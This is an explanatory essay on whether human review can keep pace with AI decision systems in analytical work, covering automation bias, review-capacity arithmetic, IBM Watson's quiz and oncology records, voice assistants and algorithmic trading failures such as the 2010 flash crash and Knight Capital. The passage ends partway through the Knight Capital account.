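# AI Decision Systems, Analytical White-Collar Work and the Speed of Human Oversight

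## The claim about analysts and the arithmetic of human review

Analytical white-collar work is office work that involves gathering information, interpreting it, and recommending or making a decision. Financial analysts, insurance underwriters, claims reviewers and doctors who read scans all do it. A decision system is software that does part of this work by ranking options, recommending one, or carrying one out.

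In the early 2010s, several writers on big data predicted that AI decision systems would soon displace most analysts. IBM's Watson had just beaten two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and companies were collecting far more data than their staff could read. The writers expected software to find the best course of action faster than analysts could, so firms would need few analysts. Those who stayed would check the quality of the software's output, but too slowly to make much difference.

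Either part could be true without the other. A firm might hand all its analysis to software and still have time to check every result. Or it might keep its analysts, give them software, and produce more analysis than anyone has time to read.

### Ford's forecast and the replies to it

The writer Martin Ford (2015) made the case for the first part at length in *White-Collar Jobs at Risk*, a chapter of *Rise of the Robots*. He started from the records that companies keep of almost everything, including transactions, emails, database queries and, in some firms, every keystroke. Learning algorithms find correlations in those records without explaining them, but Ford thought that a business seeking profit can often do without an explanation. He argued that predictions would therefore "substitute for human qualities such as experience and judgment", and that a top manager with those predictions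 would stop needing the people who gather facts and pass analysis up through the layers of management. Instead of the team, "there may be a single manager and a powerful algorithm".

Ford expected software to learn some analysts' tasks directly from the data they generated as they worked. But he thought reorganisation would probably matter more, because software wouldn't need to write an analyst's report if the manager no longer asked for one.

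His evidence gave the forecast only limited support. One example was WorkFusion, a start-up whose platform split projects between software and freelancers. A client had paid nearly $4 a record to update about 40,000 records once a year. On the platform, it updated them monthly at 20 cents each, so twelve updates cost less than one had before ($96,000 against roughly $160,000). The saving was large, but the work was clerical retrieval, where someone can look up the right answer. Another example was Quill, a program that turned business data into written reports almost instantly. The comparison between Quill and the best human analysts came from the company selling it.

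Ford also challenged the hopeful reply that people would work alongside the machines. The usual example was freestyle chess, in which teams of people consulting several chess programs could still beat any single program in 2014. Ford doubted that this would last, since another program could learn to compare the programs' moves, "especially if speed is an important factor". He also cited *Super Crunchers*, a 2007 book by the Yale professor Ian Ayres, for the finding that experts who see an algorithm's answer and keep the final say still do worse than the algorithm alone. This argument against human review does not depend on slowness, because if Ayres was right, reviewers would still do harm by overruling the algorithm even if they had unlimited time.

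McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence meets the C-suite* (2014), a set of interviews from Davos, presents the opposing view that people and software would complement each other. Its introduction called senior managers "far from obsolete". Andrew McAfee of MIT said that he had never seen a piece of technology negotiate effectively, or motivate and lead a team. His co-author Erik Brynjolfsson stressed the skill of asking the right questions, which people still need when computers supply the answers.

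Neither man offered analysts much comfort, though. Brynjolfsson said it was "not so clear" whether machines would complement people or largely replace them, and he saw examples of both. McAfee said that leaders who treat data as one input to their own decision tend to do worse than leaders who rely purely on the data. They were also talking about top executives, not analysts. A company that keeps its senior manager, gives her an algorithm and cuts the staff between them fits the McKinsey conversation about as well as it fits Ford's forecast, so it's doubtful that the two sides disagreed much about analysts.

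Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. They split almost evenly, with 48% saying yes and 52% saying no. Respondents opted in, and Pew warned that its sample was not random, so the figures describe only those respondents. The question also covered every kind of job, but some of the written answers bear on human review. Stowe Boyd, a researcher at GigaOM, expected a battery of "Watson-grade AIs" to read X-rays, with people joining only when the machines disagreed. David Hughes, a retired army colonel, thought self-driving cars would still need people who could spot the unexpected and override the automatic system. Boyd and Hughes gave people different roles in the process, and engineers have terms for such roles.

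### In, on and out of the loop

The names refer to "the loop", roughly the process by which a system reaches a decision and acts on it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, found the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. By the time of Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, there were three positions. They carry over to offices easily enough. Take software that decides on customers' refunds:

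- **In the loop:** a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A clerk signs off every refund.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The software pays, and a clerk with a screen and a stop button keeps an eye on it.
- **Out of the loop:** no person sees individual decisions before they take effect. A manager reads the monthly total.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks that the armed forces should drop this vocabulary. His first complaint is that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. His other main complaint, which matters more for office work, is that the terms set no standard for how well the person must be involved. A clerk who clicks "approve" a thousand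 times a day without reading is in the loop by definition. This is nominal review, meaning approval by a person who has not examined the matter well enough to catch an error.

DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that his systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide at "the speed of relevance". O'Shaughnessy wanted people to keep making the decisions that raised moral questions, but the system would have to identify those decisions, which is itself analysis.

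### Why a good machine is hard to check

Even a reviewer with enough time is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of software that advises on hiring, takes its formal definition of this bias from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine missed it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's bad advice.

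Better software makes fewer errors, but it also seems to make people worse at catching the ones that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) points to earlier findings that highly accurate automation raises the rate of automation bias, leaving clinicians less able to notice when the software fails. Researchers have tried training people about the bias, exposing them to failures and prompting them to verify, all with little success. Some participants followed the software even after opening information that contradicted it. The problem persists with newer software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which a language model's wrong answers swayed physicians' diagnoses.

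The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a deeper version of the problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer automates a process because operators are slow and unreliable. The operator is left with the tasks the designer can't automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong. But skill fades without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand and has since only watched it may now effectively be a beginner, and he has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators would pick up by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift.

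As an automatic system improves, the person who must step in gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training. She also saw that the first generation of operators relied on skills learned before automation, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge's separate point about checking bears more directly on the claim about analysts. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can't verify in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the firm brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, he has no clear basis for judging them. She called this "an impossible task". The alternative is to make the computer use methods and a pace that the operator can follow,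 even where that is technically less efficient.

The sudden takeover is mostly a control-room problem, because an office report, unlike a reactor, can wait overnight. The loss of skill probably does carry over to offices. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a "Missing Junior Loop": people learn to judge work by first doing the routine part of it, so a firm that automates entry-level work also cuts its future supply of reviewers. Their model is theoretical and assumes that expertise forms through junior work.

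### How much can reviewers check?

Suppose, generously, that the reviewers are skilled and free of bias. There is still the matter of hours. The relevant sum is short:

*time available per item = reviewers × hours each ÷ items*

Review time is the time a competent person needs to check one output properly. If the time available per output is shorter than this, staff cannot check everything properly, however conscientious they are. The same arithmetic can be expressed as review capacity, which is the number of outputs the available reviewers can check properly in a given period.

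Take a firm with ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on review, and a check that takes ten minutes. They have 3,600 minutes between them and can handle 360 items a day. Now the firm installs a system that produces 1,000. Proper checks would take 10,000 minutes. The firm can

- check 36% of the items and release the rest unseen;
- check all of them, at 3.6 minutes each;
- employ about 28 reviewers instead of ten;
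- let software do some of the checking, enough to take 640 items a day off the reviewers' desks.

Insurers, hospitals, armed forces and software companies have all faced some version of this choice, and their cases show how each responded. The jump in the example is also plausible. Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow* that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

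Checking only a sample lets some errors through. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 items contain an error and a full check of an item always finds it. There are then 20 errors, and checking a random 36% of the items catches about seven and misses 13. If the software were twice as accurate, about six errors would still get through, whereas none did when the firm produced 360 items and checked them all. A firm that can tell in advance which items are risky will do better.

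Checking everything faster is tempting because it leaves no visible gap in review. Some of the best evidence on its effects comes from patent offices, where promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application. Naito cites research showing that after such promotions examiners search less and grant more, and that the patents they grant are less valid on average. Faster review can also make the machine appear to have improved in the firm's own records, because the errors the firm knows about are mostly those its reviewers caught, and hastier reviewers catch fewer errors in the same output.

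A work quota can determine how long reviewers spend on each item without anybody deciding how long a proper check takes. Ford described law graduates who sorted documents for lawsuits by clicking "Relevant" or "Not Relevant" at up to eighty an hour, or as little as 45 seconds each. At that pace, the ten reviewers in the example could get through 4,800 items a day, and the firm would appear to have enough capacity.

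**Hiring** works, but if output keeps growing it doesn't work for long. Naito treats the workload as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. With a fixed staff, the time until the work outgrows the reviewers is

*t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)*

where *s* is the ratio of capacity to workload at the start and *g* is the workload's yearly growth. A firm with twice the capacity it needs and a workload growing 30% a year has 2.6 years. Doubling the staff buys another 2.6 years. So does the doubling after that, which takes twice as many new people. Slowing the growth to 15%, by contrast, stretches the original 2.6 years to about five. Naito calls his constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he limits it to places where anyone may submit material, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Where an institution controls its own caseload, as a hospital does with its scans,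 he thinks ordinary hiring and training may keep up. What makes the volume grow, then, matters at least as much as how fast the machine works.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) expects most organisations to choose **checking by software**. It argues that when verification becomes a bottleneck, they automate it instead of adding people, and the remaining staff review only uncertain or high-stakes cases. Boyd told Pew something similar about X-rays. Catalini and colleagues object that one AI system checking another gives false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. Naito adds that somebody must verify the verifier. Both objections seem strong where the check is a second opinion from a similar model, but they are much weaker in fields where a mechanical test can settle whether the output is right, which Naito excludes from his argument.

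### Three meanings of "too slow"

When people say that human review is too slow, they may mean that it can't keep up with events, with the volume of output, or with a competitor. A solution to one of these problems may not fix another.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people can in principle understand and criticise whatever a machine does, but warned that their criticism may come long after it is relevant. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. The same problem can arise when events move slowly. In Wiener's other example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The danger depends on how long people take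 to notice a problem relative to how long the harm takes to build up.

Adding reviewers doesn't shorten the check on any one decision. A ten-minute check takes ten minutes whether the firm employs ten people or a thousand. Either the decision waits for the check, or people set limits beforehand and the system enforces them. Bainbridge argued that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

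Human review can be too slow for the volume of output even when each item could wait ten minutes without harm. The capacity sum describes this problem, and more staff, quicker checks or less output will all ease it. Otherwise, a backlog builds and reviews become late. If the firm with ten reviewers insists on checking all 1,000 items properly, 640 pile up every day. After a five-day week, 3,200 are waiting, which is nearly nine days' work for the whole team.

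A firm with enough reviewers, and decisions that can wait, may still lose business to a faster rival that releases everything immediately and pays no reviewers. In the McKinsey conversation, data scientist Jeremy Howard warned that a company that doesn't adopt these methods will face one that does, and that by the time it learns to use them it will probably be too late to catch up. He was talking about adopting the technology, but the same pressure applies to checking it. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. As this gap widens, releasing unverified work becomes rational for each individual firm, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

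Whether that happens in a given trade depends on how soon errors show and who pays for them. A customer who spots a bad result the same day will go elsewhere, so the careless firm gains little. If the errors surface years later, the careful firm looks slow and expensive until then, and hiring more reviewers widens the cost gap. Catalini and colleagues instead favor liability rules that make a firm pay for the damage its unchecked output causes.

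## IBM Watson, Siri and Cortana

IBM built Watson, which Ford offered as evidence for his forecast, to play one television quiz, *Jeopardy!* The host reads out a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer has to answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. So within about three seconds, a player needs an answer and a fair idea of how likely it is to be right.

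### How Watson answered a clue

The research team called its design DeepQA, with QA standing for question answering. No single method was reliable enough, so the software ran more than a hundred and combined the results. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the scoring with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The right answer is Nixon, though it is easy to confuse him with Ford, who issued the pardon.

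The software first parsed the clue to find the part that the answer would replace, which here is "He". Most clues name the type of answer, such as a country or a chess maneuver, but about 12% don't. This clue has only a pronoun, so the software had to infer that the answer was a person.

Next, Watson searched for candidate answers. It had no internet connection during play, so it pulled several hundred possibilities from a stored library of texts such as encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. The aim was to include the right answer, because no later step could recover it if the search missed it. For 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. Simply looking the answer up in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues.

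A quick filter cut the list to about a hundred candidate answers. Watson then searched again for each one, adding the candidate's name to the query, and found passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than fifty scoring programs rated this evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest matching sequences. Ford and Nixon scored about equally well on both, since both names are in the sentence. A third program compared the grammar. The correct answer was the person who received the pardon, which in the passage is Nixon, so Ford lost points there. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

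Finally, the software merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe. A statistical model then combined each candidate's scores into a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the candidate was right, and ranked the candidates. The model had learned how much weight to give each score by training on old clues with known answers.

Watson's accuracy depended far more on the combination of its evidence scorers than on any one of them. In *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) tested the finished system on 3,508 clues it hadn't seen before. It got 71.1% right, compared with 50.0% without any of the scorers, yet removing any single scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. That made Watson robust, but it also meant that a person couldn't explain an answer by looking for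 one decisive rule. The team partly solved this by grouping the scores under headings such as location, time and reliability of sources. For a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest border, a reader could see that Bolivia scored well on popularity, because of news reports about a border dispute, and that Argentina won on geography.

### When to buzz

Watson buzzed only if its confidence was above a threshold. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain how the software calculated that threshold near the end of a game. The simplest case is a clue that both opponents have already got wrong. Let *c* be Watson's confidence, and let *E₊*, *E₋* and *E₀* be its chances of winning the game after a right answer, a wrong answer and silence. Buzzing is worth *cE₊ + (1 − c)E₋* and silence is worth *E₀*, so Watson should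 buzz when

*c > (E₀ − E₋) ÷ (E₊ − E₋)*

Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning if they stay silent, 55% if they answer correctly and 45% if they answer wrongly. The confidence threshold for buzzing is then 50%. A player who is far behind has little to lose, so the threshold can be much lower. If silence leaves a 2% chance of winning, a right answer 20% and a wrong answer 0%, the threshold is 10%. If opponents can still buzz, the calculation has more terms but works the same way.

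All this took about two hours per clue when the early system ran on one processor. Because the computer could examine each candidate separately, Ferrucci and colleagues spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and got answers in three to five seconds, roughly two hours divided by 2,500. According to IBM's white paper *Watson* (2011), the machine used in the match had 2,880 cores in 90 servers, with 16 terabytes of memory, and answered in one to six seconds.

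### The match of February 2011

Watson played two games against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, probably the best human players up to then. It finished with $77,147, compared with $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

The margin exaggerates how much better Watson was at answering questions. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of this class all wanted to buzz, Watson would get in first about 70% of the time, compared with a third if all three had equal reflexes. Its betting also helped. In simulations that held its question-answering ability fixed, better strategy raised its win rate from 50% to 70%. Watson won 39 of 55 practice games against strong former champions, which is a more realistic measure of its strength.

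The strategy software was also the part of Watson closest to what the big-data writers had in mind, because it chose between courses of action. On a few clues, called Daily Doubles, one player answers alone and decides how much to bet. Watson estimated its chance of getting the clue right, then used a model trained on millions of simulated games to estimate its chance of winning after each possible bet. Tesauro and colleagues concluded that people can't do anything like these calculations in the time available, and they hoped to apply the approach to health care, pricing and counter-terrorism. But the approach depended on a good simulator, and nobody had one for cancer patients comparable to the one for the quiz, which had fixed rules and records of about 3,000 past episodes from which to model the opponents.

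No one reviewed Watson's answers before it gave them, but that hardly mattered in a quiz. The last clue of each game, Final Jeopardy, requires an answer from every player, so Watson had to respond even when its confidence was low. In the category "US Cities", it answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks, when the right answer was Chicago. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, one of the company's engineers wore a Toronto Blue Jays jacket to the recording of the second game. Everybody learned of the mistake within seconds, and it cost Watson some of its winnings.

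### What Siri and Cortana did

Eight months after the match aired, Apple put Siri into the iPhone 4S. Siri had grown out of research at SRI International, a Californian institute, and Apple had bought the start-up behind it in 2010. Microsoft followed with Cortana in 2014, on Windows phones at first and on Windows 10 a year later. Both assistants did a much smaller job than Watson, though people often mentioned all three together.

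When a user says "Wake me at seven", speech recognition turns the sound into text. A language component then matches the text to a kind of request the assistant supports, such as setting an alarm, and picks out the details needed, such as the time. The assistant passes these to the clock, which sets the alarm, and the assistant confirms it aloud or on the screen. A question about rain goes to a weather service in the same way. If a request doesn't match any supported kind, the assistant can search the web instead.

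The uncertainty here is about what the user said and meant. The software may rank several interpretations of a sentence, and a restaurant service may sort its results by rating, but neither assistant assessed whether the user should get up at seven, which she had already decided. She can check the result in a second or two because she knows what she asked for and can see the alarm. Software like this saves some typing but has very little to do with the work of analysts.

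Microsoft probably added to the confusion by using the name Cortana for both its voice assistant on phones and the Cortana Analytics Suite, a set of tools launched in 2015 that let companies build predictive models from their own data. Only the suite was relevant to the argument about analysts.

Microsoft withdrew Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and its Windows app in 2023, and turned to Copilot, an assistant based on large language models. Siri is still on Apple's devices in late 2026, where it sets alarms, sends messages, places calls and controls appliances. In December 2024 Apple also began letting it pass harder questions to ChatGPT. Apple had promised a version of Siri in June 2024 that would draw on the user's messages and emails and carry out tasks across several apps, but postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power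 a more personal Siri, due that year. A user has more to check when an assistant reads her email and rebooks her flight than when it sets an alarm, since she may have to compare the booking with messages she hasn't read.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM wanted Watson to take on the harder task of helping doctors make decisions. After the match, Watson's project leader, Ferrucci (2013), described a medical version that would list possible answers, show the evidence for each and request the missing fact that would most raise its confidence. The doctor would then decide, so IBM planned from the start to keep a person in the loop.

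The best-known product was Watson for Oncology, which went on sale in 2015 and recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, describe more than four years of training, based on American treatment guidelines and the hospital's clinical experience. The software learned from a set of training cases that served as its standard of a right answer. For breast cancer it had a list of 270 attributes that experts had approved as relevant, including the features of the tumour, earlier treatments, other illnesses and how well the main organs worked. It took the ones that applied to the patient and sorted the treatments into three groups:

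- green, for "recommended";
- yellow, for "for consideration";
- red, for "not recommended".

It also searched the medical literature and attached articles that supported each option.

For the quiz, Watson's statistical model trained on thousands of clues, each with an answer that everyone accepted. There is no such answer for many cancer patients, and the nearest substitute was the judgment of specialists, largely from one hospital.

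### What the studies of agreement measured

Hospitals mostly tested Watson by comparing its recommendations with those of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to agree on a patient's treatment. The study that drew the most attention covered 638 breast cancer patients at the Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India, and its main result was 90% agreement.

In the first of two rounds, IBM reported, Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the board's original decisions. The board then reviewed the cases where the two had differed, without seeing which option was Watson's, and agreement rose to 90%, a change in about 110 patients. The second look was reasonable because some of the decisions were two years old and medicine had changed since. But the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so the second round couldn't lower the score. The count was also generous because a match with either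 a green or a yellow option was enough. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, also gave figures of nearly 80% for cancers that hadn't spread and 45% for those that had. Those can't average 90%, so they must come from a stricter count, probably of green options alone.

Zhou and colleagues pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea, none of them randomised. Watson's recommendations matched the board's in 81.5% of cases when both green and yellow counted as a match, and in 52.7% when only green did. Agreement also varied a good deal by disease, and was only 42% for stomach cancer that had spread, even with yellow counted. In almost 10% of the cases with full data, the doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson marked red.

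Either somebody was wrong in those cases or the right treatment depends on where the patient lives, as it clearly sometimes does. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a study of how the software affected novice and expert oncologists, cites a Chinese review in which cost was the main reason for disagreement.

A high rate of agreement also wouldn't show that Watson improved treatment. If Watson and the board always chose the same treatment, patients would get the same care as they would without Watson. Software can improve treatment only where it differs from the doctors, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which was right in those cases. Where they agree, they may both be wrong. A better test would be whether patients treated with Watson's advice lived longer or suffered less than similar patients treated without it. Zhou and colleagues could pool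 only treatment plans because they had no such comparison.

### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) tried to find out whether doctors' decisions or Watson's recommendations were right. The patients had already been treated, without Watson, for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The researchers paired each treatment with a green (recommended) option from Watson, and the two were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. A panel of experienced oncologists judged the rest without knowing which treatment came from the software.

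The panel found Watson's option alone unacceptable in 47 pairs, the doctors' choice alone in 19, and both in 28. The study counted identical pairs as acceptable, so Watson's advice was unacceptable in 75 of 313 pairs (24%) and the doctors' in 47 (15%). Most of the gap came from lung and colon cancer, and the rates for breast cancer were nearly equal.

The study defined "acceptable" as in line with the hospital's own practice, which favored the hospital's doctors. But the researchers kept only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, which favored Watson, and several of them worked for IBM. They concluded that Watson's options were generally consistent with the oncologists' recommendations. That fairly describes the 70% of pairs in which the panel accepted both, but it leaves out which side erred more often in the other 30%.

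The individual cases are more encouraging for the idea of people and software working together. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the panel rejected Watson's chemotherapy as too toxic at that age. For another lung patient, the doctors erred by giving only palliative radiation instead of the chemotherapy Watson had recommended. At least one of the two options was acceptable in 285 pairs, or 91%, so a reviewer who saw both and always chose well would have beaten the doctors' 85% and Watson's 76%. But the reviewer would have to be about as good as a panel of senior oncologists and avoid being swayed by a green label.

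### MD Anderson and the reports of unsafe advice

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started a separate project with IBM in 2012. Its Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials. The hospital had spent $62.1 million by the time it put the project on hold in 2016. The University of Texas, which the hospital is part of, ordered an audit. The audit found that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

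The audit covered procurement and didn't assess Watson's medical advice, although people often cite it as proof that the advice was bad. Its most relevant finding here is that the hospital had changed its patient records system and nobody had updated the Advisor to work with the new one. As a result, the Advisor couldn't use current patient data, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*. Doctors never used it in ordinary care. IBM replied that the research had succeeded and that MD Anderson could probably have put the system to use if it had chosen to.

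The direct evidence of bad advice concerns Watson for Oncology. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations. According to the documents, the cause was that Watson had been trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones. In one example, Watson suggested a drug combination that included bevacizumab, which can cause serious bleeding, for a lung cancer patient who already had severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that this patient was hypothetical and part of a test. IBM said it had kept improving the product in response to customer feedback.

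Those replies are reasonable as far as they go, and the documents don't show that anyone was harmed. But the Bangkok panel found a similar problem in the case of a real patient with advanced lung cancer. It rejected Watson's recommendation partly because the bevacizumab in it carried a risk of bleeding. The doctors there had chosen their treatment without consulting Watson, so the patient never received the one Watson recommended.

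In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. The press reported a price of more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies, so the venture was a commercial failure, though much of what it sold was databases and imaging software that had little to do with the Watson system that won Jeopardy!

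### Speed or quality?

Watson was faster than the doctors. At Manipal, the board took about 12 minutes to decide on a treatment and Watson took a median of 40 seconds, according to Syneos Health Communications, a marketing firm. The comparison may overstate Watson's advantage, because someone has to enter the patient's details first. In Bangkok, trained nurses typed them in by hand and an oncologist checked them.

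Even if the figures are right, the board could keep up with the cases. At 12 minutes each, the 638 Manipal patients would take 128 hours, or about an hour and a quarter a week over two years. The meetings are expensive because 12 to 15 specialists attend, but a treatment plan for cancer can usually wait a few days for a meeting, so saving eleven minutes on the decision wouldn't have helped the patient much. At MD Anderson, doctors had nothing to review because the system never reached them.

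The quality of its advice limited Watson's usefulness, as did the difficulty of connecting the software to a hospital's records and local practice. A doctor who knows that about a quarter of the recommendations are unacceptable has to think through every case anyway, so the software saves her very little work. The forecast was that machines would find the best course of action faster than the experts. In oncology, Watson was faster but did not reliably find the best course, so hospitals had no reason to do without their specialists.

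The other half of the forecast, that people would check the output too slowly to matter, was never properly tested here. Hospitals used Watson for a small number of decisions that could wait, and a doctor approved each one. Better software could still change that, and Microsoft's 2026 diagnostic system, which outscored physicians on simulated cases, is much better than Watson. But this kind of review would be too slow only if recommendations arrived in far greater numbers or the decisions couldn't wait for a meeting.

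## Securities trading at machine speed

An order to buy shares can be out of date within a fraction of a second, whereas a cancer patient's treatment plan can usually wait a few days. By 2010, high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell at very high speed, made up more than half the volume in US shares, according to an estimate in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. Nobody approves these orders one at a time, so trading firms and exchanges have had to find other ways to control them.

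### From market data to an order

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists the open offers to buy and sell. Each time the book changes, the exchange sends out an update, and a trading program updates its own copy and recalculates whatever its rules depend on. If the result calls for a trade, the program sets a price and a quantity. A router then chooses where to send the order, often splitting one large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. When the exchange finds a match, it reports the trade, and the program subtracts those shares from the number it still has to buy or sell.

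Some trading programs only carry out a person's decision, such as selling a fund's holdings over an afternoon. Others also choose the trades. Suppose someone is offering a share at $20.01 when the price of a stock-index contract jumps, so the share is now probably worth $20.03. The first program to react can buy at $20.01 before the seller changes the offer. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found a pattern that fits this. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds.

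The SEC put the response time of the fastest systems at under a millisecond. A person needs roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and at least several seconds to read an order and think about it. Algorithms could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, one such program would need 10,000 reviewers. Each order would still arrive ten seconds late, after a competitor had taken the trade.

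### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. They published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the findings at length.

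The market was already volatile, with fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. People had decided to sell and had chosen the program's settings. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

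Tying sales to volume is sensible on an ordinary day, because a busy market can usually absorb more, but it works badly when the market is busy because traders are rushing to sell. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If alarmed traders double the volume, the program doubles its sales, however far the price has dropped.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they don't hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all traders whose business was buying and reselling within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000. At 2:45:28 offers to buy in the order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

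At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software guards against chains of stop orders. A stop order to sell takes effect once the price falls to a set level, and the sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next one. The software pauses trading if such a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

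The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to work out why the market was falling. It presumably helped because it gave buyers, many of them programs, time to put orders back in the order book.

It covered only the E-mini, though, and individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. A halt across the whole stock market would have required the Dow Jones index to fall by at least 10%, and it fell by about 9%. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

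The selling program's share of the blame is disputed. In a reply reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program ran, and that market sentiment had worsened before it started. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell, so the crash doesn't seem to have required a sudden change in their behavior. The CME also called the orders legitimate hedges. If that's right, a person reviewing them one by one would probably have approved them all.

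### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's failure was an ordinary software mistake inside one firm, a broker whose trades made up about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight had written new code for its order router so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

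Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test Power Peg again. As a result, the reused setting on the eighth server switched on a function that could keep sending orders indefinitely.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned Knight of the problem, but it hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they came in, and nobody acted on them.

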